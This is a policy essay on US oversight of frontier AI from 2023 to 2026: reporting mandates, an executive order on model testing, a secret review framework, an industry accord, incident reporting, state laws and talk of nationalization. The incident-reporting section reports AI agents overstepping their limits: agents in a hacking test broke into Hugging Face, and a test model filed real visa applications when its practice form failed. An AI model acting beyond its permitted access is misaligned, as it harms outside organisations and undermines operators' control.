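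Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), to match the administration's new term for AI. The center has had trouble keeping staff. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* describes a director who lost the job within days of being hired in April 2026 and a successor who resigned after a few months. The center has stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

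CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. At its May 2026 sales rate, Anthropic took in $10 million in under two hours. A center this small can test a handful of models, but it could hardly check the security and training plans of every large developer, even if it had the legal authority.

Its independence is also in doubt. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. Two former officials told AP in November that the center's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings to please the industry, while a developer on bad terms with the administration might fear that it will make them harsher. Others think closer ties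 to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

### Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had powerful hacking abilities, and the White House began drafting an order on testing such models. Trump withdrew a draft on 21 May, reportedly because he worried it would put American companies at a disadvantage to Chinese ones. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the draft would have asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days. On 2 June Trump signed a version with a 30-day limit.

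Much of the order concerns the government's own computers. It gives agencies 30 days to strengthen their cyber defenses, and it tells the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse through which companies and officials can find and fix software flaws together. Section 3 deals with developers. According to the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the official text, agencies had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which a developer could:

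- ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model";
- give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners";
- work with the government to choose those partners.

The director of the NSA consults other officials and decides which models are covered, based on classified tests of their cyber abilities. Developers could calculate for themselves whether they had to report under the 2023 order, but under the 2026 order they have to ask. The newer test is better in one way, since it measures what a model can do instead of how much computation went into it. But it measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

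Just Security, a law and policy website, argues that the 30 days run before a model's release to trusted partners. Press reports often described them instead as a review before public release. The order sets no limit on how long a model may stay with those partners, so a developer and the government could in theory agree never to release it to the public.

Trump included two disclaimers in the order. Section 3(c) bars reading section 3 as authority for mandatory licensing or approval of models before release. Section 5(c) bars anyone from using the order to claim rights against the government in court. Section 3(c) protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials can do under section 3. Another provision preserves every power that agencies already have by statute. When Commerce imposed export controls on Anthropic ten days later, it relied on a 2018 law that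 section 3(c) does not affect.

### The framework nobody published

Agencies finished the voluntary AI testing framework on schedule, by 1 August, a White House official told Semafor. On 4 August the administration briefed companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). The administration did not release the document, the testing metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). The framework was still unpublished in mid-October.

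Classifying the tests makes sense because publishing them would let developers train models to pass and would show hostile governments which hacking abilities worry Washington most. That reason would not justify classifying the rest of the framework, such as how long a review lasts, who may be a trusted partner and what a developer can do if it disagrees with the NSA.

Keeping the framework secret favors companies that attended the preview. Open-source developers were largely absent, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. A startup with a strong programming model may not know whether officials would want to see the model, what they would do with it, or what the startup would commit to by joining. A coalition of groups from the left and right has asked the White House to publish the text. Gold (2026) reported in *Democrats press White House on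 still-secret AI framework* that two Democratic senators also asked in October how much the industry had influenced it.

### Is it licensing in fact?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the administration has created a licensing system without a law. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in October in the legal publication *Lawfare*, lists what outsiders still didn't know, including which models the framework covers and whether a participant may share its models with foreign governments. British testers, for example, have often examined American models before release.

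In the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), Conner concedes that no single step created a licensing system but argues that together the steps amount to one. After Commerce shut down Anthropic's models in June, OpenAI planned to release GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead gave the model only to a small group of partners, whose names it shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch.

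Conner worries most about abuse. Officials could give a model to the Republican National Committee before an election and not to the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while clearing a competitor's. He has no evidence that they have done either, but he argues that under secret rules nobody would know.

People who disagree with Conner about much else share part of his view. On the day of OpenAI's limited release, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning think tank Foundation for American Innovation, called the order a de facto preapproval system. In *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026), Kristian Stout of the International Center for Law & Economics praised the order for rejecting mandatory licenses, but warned that classified benchmarks could turn a voluntary review into a gatekeeping system that favors established companies.

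Calling this "licensing" overstates the law. Under a licensing system, a company that goes ahead without the required license breaks the law. OpenAI could legally have released GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, unless Commerce had first sent it a letter like Anthropic's. Conner also assumes that OpenAI agreed because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but Lawfare reports that OpenAI promised early access within days of the order's signing, so probably before Commerce acted. Sam Altman said then that the order "gets the balance right". The framework's terms had not yet been set, so a company that cooperated early could hope to influence them.

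Still, a developer planning a release in late 2026 has to consider more than the law. Officials have withdrawn one company's models and delayed another's, and the developer can't read the standard they would use to decide whether to act against its model. For the few companies with the most to lose, a government request now works much like a permit requirement whose conditions they don't know.

### The White House accord

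On 29 September 2026, Trump met technology executives after a summer in which AI agents had repeatedly broken out of tests and into other organizations' computers. Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose SpaceX now makes the Grok models, signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon attended but did not sign, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026).

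The signatories promised to monitor their models for dangerous behavior during training and use, have internal teams verify that the monitoring works, hire outside auditors, and have an independent board committee review the audits and enforce repairs. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. Trump called the accord "morally binding".

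None of the four layers sends an auditor's report to the government, so the accord did little for officials who wanted to know what the companies were doing. It may still improve safety, because an outside auditor can look inside a company, while CAISI can only test from outside. Its effect depends on who the auditors are and whether a board would stop a profitable model on their advice.

The accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the administration met the signatories and announced some, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The companies agreed to form their internal teams and hire auditors by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards, which they will write themselves, by 31 January 2027. Their board committees "will aim" to hold a first compliance review by the January deadline.

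### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate AI policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, heads it. The other leaders are Emil Michael of the Pentagon, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director. Stan points out that the Force has no statutory authority and no budget.

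Its members do have powers in their own agencies. Ferguson's FTC is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and is expected to compel documents and testimony. In its 1950 salt case, the Supreme Court upheld the FTC's broad demands for reports. FTC demands are therefore probably the closest thing to the old mandate that the federal government now uses, although they concern past conduct and do not give officials regular notice of future training runs.

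The Force's first project was incident reporting. In July, OpenAI agents taking a hacking test had broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department. The model was supposed to fill out a practice form, but when the practice page failed to load, it found the real one. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Force responded that developers must disclose such incidents immediately. At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the Force asked Michael to design the reporting process.

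The next day, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which lists ten voluntary practices. The ninth is "Notify Government". The guidance defines a "control incident" as an AI agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that get around its operator's limits. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026) explains that an agent tricked by an attacker's hidden instructions doesn't count, because someone did instruct it. The Hugging Face break-in and the visa applications would probably both count as control incidents.

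The 2023 mandate would mostly have missed this information, because its reports covered tests and plans. But the Force cannot require anyone to report. Clayton said on 17 October that it was considering mandatory reports, and it has 120 days to give Trump its recommendations, according to MeriTalk (2026). That puts the deadline in February 2027.

If the Force recommends a duty to report, that duty will need a legal basis. The obvious candidate is section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which Biden used. It would have the same weakness, since a report that an agent filed false visa applications has even less to do with industrial capacity than a test of whether a model can help with pathogens. An administration that revoked Biden's order might also be reluctant to revive its legal basis. The other option is a new statute.

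### State laws

While federal reporting became voluntary, some states made it compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, the general threshold in Biden's order. It also counts later training runs toward a model's total, while the BIS draft had left unclear whether they counted.

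Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish their safety plans and normally send the state a quarterly summary of the catastrophic risks they see in using their models internally. The summaries are the closest remaining equivalent to the quarterly reports that BIS proposed in 2024. The maximum penalty is $1 million for each violation, a hundred times the fine under section 705.

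SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury, and most of the other categories require physical harm or a catastrophe. California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not qualify, according to *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a study by the AI policy research group GovAI. OpenAI did notify European Union authorities. The EU's AI law has its own reporting rules, but GovAI notes that they do not require an independent investigation.

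New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois law also requires some reporting. All these laws focus on the largest developers. Matias and Zhang argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (2026), a response to the New York rules, that this focus leaves out a growing danger. They cite University of Toronto researchers who showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads.

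California may go further. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom released proposals for wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing, and state power to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Under the proposals, the state could also cap the use of AI models to design their successors. Newsom had already signed two bills that set up a system of independent verifiers and a registry of AI auditors. But the proposals are recommendations, and he leaves office in January, so the next governor and the legislature will decide whether to adopt them. The Trump administration has opposed state AI laws, and in December 2025 the president ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

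### How the new arrangement compares

| | 2023 mandate | 2026 federal framework | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Section 705 of the Defense Production Act | Executive order and the companies' consent | State statute |
| Who is covered | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, and owners of large clusters | Developers that take part and whose models the NSA designates | Developers above 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue |
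| What the government gets | Training plans, security measures, test results, cluster locations | Access to the model | Risk summaries and reports of serious incidents |
| Publicity | Public rules, confidential answers | Unpublished rules, classified tests | Public rules and safety plans, confidential incident reports |
| Penalty | Up to $10,000 and a year in prison | None, but Commerce can turn to export controls | Up to $1 million per violation for the larger developers |
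| Courts | A company could refuse and contest the demand | Little to contest until officials impose a control | A company can defend itself if the state sues |

The federal government knows more about finished models than it did in 2024, at least about the hacking ability of models from companies that cooperate. It knows less about future models, because no federal program now regularly collects companies' training plans or the locations of their clusters. That loss is partly theoretical, since BIS only ever sent one survey.

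In 2023, a developer had a published duty to report but was free to release its model. In 2026, it has no duty to take part, but officials who dislike its model can use a much stronger power, under standards the developer may never have seen. The Cato Institute adds that no agency is clearly responsible for judging whether companies are keeping their promises, and that no threshold defines a breach.

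Conner thinks the government may sometimes need to restrict a model, and he wants Congress to grant a temporary power to do so, with mandatory disclosure, court review and a way for Congress to overrule the president. He describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts. The Congressional Research Service lists another, H.R. 6356, which would require evaluations before certain models are deployed. Any of these bills not passed before the new Congress begins on 3 January 2027 will expire and have to be reintroduced.

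## Did the AI companies expect the state to take control?

Some people in and around the AI companies expected the government to eventually run the most advanced AI projects, but they seldom cited the 2023 reporting mandate as a reason. The idea was older than the mandate, and executives discussed it most openly in 2026, after the Pentagon had threatened Anthropic. The most dramatic claim about Biden officials' plans comes from Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests mainly in start-ups too small for the mandate to cover.

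### How the developers received the order

The large companies reacted politely in public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called Biden's order "another critical step forward" in governing AI, and Anthropic welcomed the larger role the order gave NIST in testing. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the order had "some great parts" but that the government should avoid slowing down smaller companies and research teams. None of these statements treated the reporting duty as a step toward state control.

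Companies that had made voluntary commitments at the White House three months earlier could hardly have attacked the order, so their polite public response proves little. Ben Buchanan, Biden's AI adviser, described a cooler private reaction in a March 2025 *New York Times* podcast. According to Metacast's automatic transcript, *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, he said that the laboratories "never knew that was coming" and "weren't all thrilled about it". He was rebutting the charge that they had asked for the rule to hold back smaller rivals, so he had reason to stress their displeasure. Still, a company whose voluntary promise becomes a legal duty without warning learns something about how far officials will go.

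Before the mandate, OpenAI had proposed a much larger role for government. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models and be able to revoke those licenses. Days later, he and two colleagues published an essay suggesting that major governments could set up a project that many existing AI efforts would join. OpenAI may have had selfish reasons, since licenses can burden competitors. But its leaders suggested a government project five months before Biden signed the order, so the mandate can't have given them the idea.

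Investors were more hostile. In November 2023 Andreessen, his business partner Ben Horowitz and others, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, sent Biden a letter about the order. They objected on grounds of cost and competition, fearing that its definition of a dual-use foundation model would burden small companies and developers of open models. Buchanan tried to calm such worries in January 2024, telling Boak that officials were "not trying to upend the apple cart".

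The argument over BIS's September 2024 draft rule was also mostly about burden, legal authority and whether the reports would be useful. The Future of Life Institute and IAPS asked BIS for stronger reporting in their comments, but they were outside groups with no models the government could take. Companies often leave such comments to trade associations, so it is hard to tell what any one developer feared.

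### Forecasts of a government project

The best-known forecast of state control came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI had fired in April 2024. In his essay *Situational Awareness*, published that June, he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all intellectual work as well as people.

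He expected AI to improve quickly. If AI systems could soon do AI research themselves, he argued, they might quickly become far more capable than people, and whoever had them would gain a decisive military advantage. He thought private companies could not protect such systems from Chinese spies, and that officials would not leave something that powerful under the command of a San Francisco start-up. He expected the US government to recognize this around 2026 or 2027 and then move the leading researchers into a secure facility.

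Aschenbrenner thought cloud companies, AI developers and the government might form a joint venture, much as defense contractors work for the Pentagon. He did not expect soldiers to seize laboratories. He compared the way developers might "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) join with the commitments they had made at the White House in July 2023, not with the legal duty that followed. His main reason for expecting state control did not depend on Biden's use of the Defense Production Act.

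The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, formally endorsed a similar idea in November 2024, when it urged Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. In March 2025, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, and Dan Hendrycks opposed such a project, arguing that it would probably provoke China into sabotage or a dangerous race.

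Outside researchers have connected a takeover with the Act more directly. In *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, officials plan to use the Act to take computers from trailing companies and give them to the leading one. In a footnote to *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a legal route by which the government could make companies accept its contracts and allocate so much computing power to its own project that nobody else could train a frontier model. The effect would be close to nationalization, although ownership would not change. She notes that lawyers dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

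Both scenarios depend on the government's power under Title I to direct production. A developer that read section 705 carefully in 2023 would have known that it only let the government ask questions, but one that had never dealt with the Act might have taken the reporting mandate as a reminder of Title I.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) also treat a "US National Project" as one of four possible futures. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that favors an international halt to frontier AI, and they consider a national project very dangerous. They credit the idea to Aschenbrenner and to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, but warn that they may have misrepresented others' views. That warning applies to Amodei, whose October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* proposed that a coalition of democracies gain and keep a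 lead in AI, which does not require the government to own or run an AI company.

Barnett and Scher, like Aschenbrenner, expect governments to step in because AI will become militarily and economically important. For people with this view, the mandate was at most an early example of the intervention they already expected.

### Andreessen's White House meetings

Andreessen and Horowitz met Biden officials in Washington in May 2024, and that July they endorsed Donald Trump. They have since described the meetings several times, and their accounts have become more alarming.

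Their July version was fairly mild. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* quotes Horowitz complaining that White House officials think they know "that startups aren't going to be important" and that only a few companies will be able to build big models, which is an opinion about where the market was heading.

In November Andreessen told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had described a plan for "full government control". According to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*, he said officials wanted a few large companies that the government would completely regulate and control, and had told him not to bother starting new ones. He repeated the story to the journalist Bari Weiss in December. In TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024), he calls the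 meetings "absolutely horrifying" and the young staff "radicalized".

According to a *New York Times* interview quoted by the website Mind Matters, Andreessen and Horowitz told officials that nobody could ban open-source AI because it was just mathematics and code. Officials supposedly answered that the government had classified "entire areas of physics" during the Cold War and could do the same for AI. No law like the Atomic Energy Act covers AI. An official may still have said this, since people in meetings often claim more power than they have.

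Buchanan had met Andreessen once. The host of the *Times* podcast played him a clip of the story and asked whether it matched their conversation. Buchanan did not flatly deny it. He recalled Andreessen raising concerns about start-ups and competition, and pointed to the administration's record, including a long section on competition in the 2023 order and a policy of buying AI from a wide variety of suppliers.

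The public record supports Buchanan on policy. In its account of a January 2024 meeting, the White House (2024) promised to promote competition in AI. In July 2024, two months after the disputed meetings, the Commerce Department reported that there was not yet enough evidence to restrict models with published weights. An administration that had decided to ban these models would be very unlikely to have published that finding.

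Altman rejected the story. "I don't think it's true," he told Weiss in an interview, according to Fox Business' *ChatGPT CEO talks Elon Musk feud, criticizes Biden admin AI regulation*. He had been in meetings with the administration and other companies, and said there had been "never anything like that". He also doubted that the administration was competent enough to carry out such a plan. Altman had not been in Andreessen's meetings, and he had an interest in denying a scheme that would have made OpenAI one of the few favored companies. Still, he was speaking after Trump's election, when he had little to gain from protecting Biden.

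David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, posted "True" above a clip of Andreessen's account in March 2026 and added that the Biden officials responsible had gone to work for Anthropic. MRC Free Speech America (2026), a conservative advocacy group, presented the post as support for Andreessen. But Sacks was not a Biden official, and he posted two days after the government expelled Anthropic, so he had a political reason to repeat the story.

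The podcast host suggested a plausible compromise between the two accounts. People worried about AI safety had long argued that the government would eventually need to control the most powerful models, and that their weights could not circulate freely. If an official described that future, or predicted that training costs would leave only a few companies, two start-up investors could have thought he was announcing a plan. Horowitz's milder version fits this reading well.

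Even if Andreessen's account of what the officials said is accurate, it concerns start-ups, secrecy and open models, none of which the mandate restricted. He also had other grievances. According to The Free Press' *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*, he thought the election was existential for crypto and start-ups as well as for AI, and he gave at least $4.5 million to groups supporting Trump.

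### Executives on nationalization in 2026

According to *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon* (Goldman, 2026), OpenAI made its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, hours after Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The next day Altman took questions about it on X and found that many were really about nationalization.

Altman wrote that he had long thought it might be better for the government to build AGI, but that this didn't seem "super likely on the current trajectory". He did think a close partnership between governments and AI companies was very important. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* summarizes him as thinking that the industry should expect the threat of nationalization in the long term. This is misleading, because he said a government project was unlikely and might be desirable.

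In an exchange reposted by the discussion site SoylentNews, a user asked Katherine Mulligan, OpenAI's head of national security partnerships, whether the company's contracts would oblige it to give the Pentagon access to an AGI. "No," she answered. "We control which models we deploy." But the Defense Production Act lets the government demand things a contract does not promise, so her answer did not address the threat Hegseth had made to Anthropic that week.

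Alex Karp, the chief executive of Palantir, put it much more bluntly at a conference held by Andreessen's firm. He said that if Silicon Valley took people's white-collar jobs and refused to help the military, the country would nationalize the industry's technology. Elon Musk replied online that this was a good point. Karp sells software to the military, so the warning suited his business. He also presented nationalization as a punishment for uncooperative companies, which is closer to Hegseth's position in February 2026 than to anything in Biden's order.

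Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* technology journalist, said on his podcast that serious people had been talking about nationalization "for several years". He called the Anthropic dispute an "early dress rehearsal" for it. His remark is secondhand, and he did not name the people or say when they began to worry. If they began before October 2023, they could not have got the idea from the mandate.

Amodei took a middle position in September 2026. He was uncomfortable with private companies building AI but preferred joint governance to government control alone, according to *Anthropic CEO Says He’s 'Uncomfortable' With AI Being Built by Private Companies* (Bolt, 2026). By then, his company had lost its government contracts and had its newest models withdrawn for 18 days. He still wanted the government to have a large role, which suggests that he saw state involvement as quite different from state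 control.

### How likely was it, and what would count?

Few of these people gave a probability. Aschenbrenner gave a date, Altman said "not super likely", and Hastings-Woodhouse reported that experts disagree and declined to take a position. Anyone estimating the probability of nationalization would first have to define it.

Dolan's *Automatic for the people?* recounts that Senator Bernie Sanders called in June 2026 for the government to take 50 percent of the big AI companies. Administration officials were meanwhile discussing with Altman and others whether companies might voluntarily hand over shares. Trump liked the idea of "a partnership with the American public". Investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, so a 50 percent stake in it would have been worth $190 billion. A 5 percent stake, the size OpenAI proposed for itself in July, would have been worth $19 billion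 at that valuation and would not have given the government control.

Kalash (2026, *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*) considers it unlikely that governments will seize AI companies. But he counts equity stakes, dependence on government contracts, export controls and national security vetoes as nationalization, and he says that nationalization in this sense has already begun. Forecasters should give a much lower probability to the government owning most of a frontier developer by 2028 than to it owning any shares. Officials have been able to keep a frontier model off the market since June 2026.

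Kalash's definition is too broad for judging the mandate, because it would count almost any industrial policy as nationalization. But it explains how executives could honestly say both that nationalization was unlikely and that they expected the government to have much more power over them.

### What a frightening mandate should have changed

If the mandate had made state control look near, there should be some trace of it outside the companies. Three effects would be reasonable to expect:

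- People at the companies would mention the mandate when explaining why they expected control.
- The companies would change their conduct after October 2023 and relax after Trump revoked the order in January 2025.
- The companies with the most to report would change the most.

Most of the statements above fail the first test. Andreessen and Horowitz supported the Republican promise to repeal Biden's order because they thought the order hindered innovation. Aschenbrenner, Karp and Altman gave reasons unrelated to the reporting mandate. In 2026 *Fortune* called a use of the Defense Production Act "a sort of soft nationalization", but it was referring to Hegseth's threat to make Anthropic accept a contract.

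The AI companies' silence about a state takeover is only weak evidence that they did not expect one, since a company that feared a takeover would not want to say so while raising money or seeking the government's goodwill. Their conduct is harder to hide, and their growing work with the military is the most visible change of the period.

### Defense work before and after the mandate

The dates below come from the companies' and the government's announcements and from press reports at the time.

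| Date | Step | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI join a hacking-defense competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency | Before the order |
| 10 January 2024 | OpenAI drops its blanket ban on "military and warfare" uses | 72 days after the order, 16 days before the survey |
| June 2024 | Anthropic begins to let selected agencies use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis | After the survey |
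| 4 November 2024 | Meta opens its Llama models to US defense agencies and contractors | The day before the election |
| 7 November 2024 | Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon offer Claude to defense and intelligence agencies | Two days after the election |
| 4 December 2024 | OpenAI and the arms maker Anduril agree to work on defenses against drones | Before the revocation |
| 4 February 2025 | Google drops its pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | 15 days after the revocation |
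| June and July 2025 | The Pentagon awards contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | About five to six months after the revocation |

OpenAI's policy change is the best candidate for an effect of the mandate, because it came soon after the order. OpenAI kept its ban on using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said it was already working with DARPA on cybersecurity tools and that the old wording seemed to rule out such projects. That work began with the competition of August 2023, so OpenAI already had a reason to change its policy when the order was issued. The change also came before BIS sent its survey, although OpenAI knew from the order that a demand was due by the end of January.

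The companies kept moving toward military work after Trump canceled the mandate in January 2025. Google dropped its 2018 pledge not to develop AI for weapons, and the Pentagon signed its largest contracts with the developers that summer. If fear of the mandate had been driving the companies toward the military, they should have become less eager once it was gone.

There are two good objections to this reasoning. First, large contracts take months to negotiate, so some of the 2025 agreements may have grown out of decisions made in 2024. Second, the revocation left section 705 and Title I in force, so a company that feared the Act itself had no reason to relax. The second objection is hard to refute, but it also weakens the case that the mandate was important, because the fear would then come from a law that had existed since 1950.

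Defense work is also ambiguous evidence that a company feared state control. Such a company might work with the Pentagon to make itself useful, or stay away to avoid becoming indispensable. It would have had clearer ways to avoid control, such as keeping its training runs below 10²⁶ operations, building its clusters abroad, or publishing its weights before anyone could restrict them.

The American developers did little to keep their machines out of the government's reach. In 2024 Musk's xAI built a cluster of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Memphis, Tennessee. Each chip can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so the cluster sat almost exactly at the order's reporting threshold, and xAI then doubled it. Outside researchers estimate that training its Grok 3 model took several times 10²⁶ operations, and xAI did most of that training before Trump revoked the order.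 Other companies were also planning much larger data centers in the United States. They would hardly have put so many valuable machines where the government could take them if they had expected it to do so soon.

The companies showed a few signs of relaxation in 2025. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro that March without the safety report that usually came with its models, and published the report weeks later. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 in April, saying it was not a frontier model. But the mandate never required these public reports, and the companies were under pressure to release models quickly. Anthropic and OpenAI's testing agreements with the government continued.

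### Did the most exposed companies move most?

OpenAI and Google were the developers most likely to cross the model threshold soon. Microsoft, Amazon and Meta could also have had to report because they owned large computing clusters. OpenAI changed its policy on military use early, as we would expect if it feared state control. Google did not change its weapons policy until after the mandate ended, although it had sold cloud services to the Pentagon since 2022.

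Meta also fits poorly. It opened Llama to the military three months before Google changed its policy, but the largest Llama model of 2024 had used 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, well under half the reporting threshold. The loudest warnings about government control came from Andreessen and Horowitz, whose start-ups would mostly have had nothing to report. They worried that rules a large company can easily afford can ruin a small one, leaving their start-ups to lose to OpenAI. A company in OpenAI's position had no reason to share that worry.

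This comparison can't prove much, because it covers only half a dozen companies, each with its own history. But it makes it hard to argue that the developers responded in proportion to their legal exposure.

Investors' behavior is weak evidence for the same conclusion. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) reports that investors valued Anthropic at $18.5 billion in February 2024, weeks after the survey, and at $61.5 billion in March 2025. If they had seen a 10 percent chance that the government would take the company without paying, they would have valued it about a tenth lower, so the 2025 valuation would have been about $68 billion without that risk. A discount of that size would be undetectable in a valuation that more than tripled in about a year. The real discount would probably have been smaller, since the Constitution requires the government to pay for property it takes.

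Grogan thinks the government is bringing AI under its authority, as it has with other technologies that matter in war. He bases this on the 2026 action against Anthropic and on the nature of the technology. His preprint was written with hindsight, so it can't show what an AI company's board thought in 2023.

### Other reasons to work with the Pentagon

The early contracts were small for such fast-growing companies, which weakens the most obvious alternative explanation, money. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $10 billion in June 2025, so a one-year contract worth up to $200 million could have added at most 2 percent. Meta gives Llama away, so it earned little or nothing directly. The companies may have cared more about later contracts, security clearances and influence in Washington. There was more to gain by February 2026, when OpenAI took up military work within hours of Anthropic's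 expulsion, because Claude had been the only model on the military's classified systems.

Altman also said OpenAI had moved fast partly to help resolve the government's dispute with Anthropic, according to Fox Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman answers questions on new Pentagon deal*. He told users that the government had not threatened OpenAI into the deal, but called the government's treatment of Anthropic "an extremely scary precedent", as Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports. Within days he was renegotiating the agreement, which he admitted had been "opportunistic and sloppy", according to Nolan (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI is renegotiating with the Pentagon*. His admission is more consistent with a company hurrying to win business than with one acting under orders, but the government had just expelled OpenAI's rival, which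 could have put pressure on OpenAI without a separate threat.

Competition with China explains some of the timing. Andreessen was already citing it in July 2023, when he argued that Chinese companies would sell AI surveillance to other governments and that this changed the American debate (Fortune, 2023). Meta opened Llama to the US military three days after Reuters reported that Chinese researchers linked to the People's Liberation Army had used an older Llama model. When Google dropped its weapons pledge, it cited a global competition for AI leadership and argued that democracies should lead. This argument also suited companies that wanted fewer rules and more government business.

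Politics explains Google's decision better than Anthropic's. Google acted two weeks after the inauguration of a president who disliked limits on AI. Anthropic announced its partnership two days after the election, but three companies can't negotiate a deal like that in two days, so they must have prepared it under Biden, before the result was known.

Military demand was probably the most important factor. The Pentagon set up a task force on generative AI in August 2023, before the order. On 24 October 2024 Biden signed a national security memorandum that told defense and intelligence agencies to adopt advanced AI faster and prohibited some uses. Meta and Anthropic made their announcements within the next two weeks.

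Biden's October 2023 order had required officials to write that memorandum, in a section separate from the reporting mandate. So the order may well have brought developers closer to the military by making the government a better customer. From outside, this would look much like companies cooperating out of fear.

In 2026, developers acknowledged that government pressure had changed what they did with their products. Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with the Trump administration before going ahead with a release, but he gave no details (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). No developer publicly delayed or changed a model because of the January 2024 survey, though the two cases aren't fully comparable because the survey didn't ask for any changes.

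### The missing internal records

The public evidence can't establish what executives privately believed. The most useful records would be board minutes, legal advice and messages from the three months between Biden's order and the survey. A November 2023 memo in which a company asked its lawyers whether the government could use Title I to demand its model would be strong evidence that the mandate had raised the question of control. A Pentagon proposal drafted before October 2023 would be evidence against that. The companies' survey answers might help a little, but BIS has to keep them confidential.

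Lawsuits may bring out some records, as they did with internal emails about the Anthropic dispute. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing in 2026 to sell shares to the public, which requires a company to disclose the main risks to its business. Those disclosures will almost certainly mention government control, but lawyers writing them after the events of 2026 would include it whether or not anyone at the company had worried about it in 2023.
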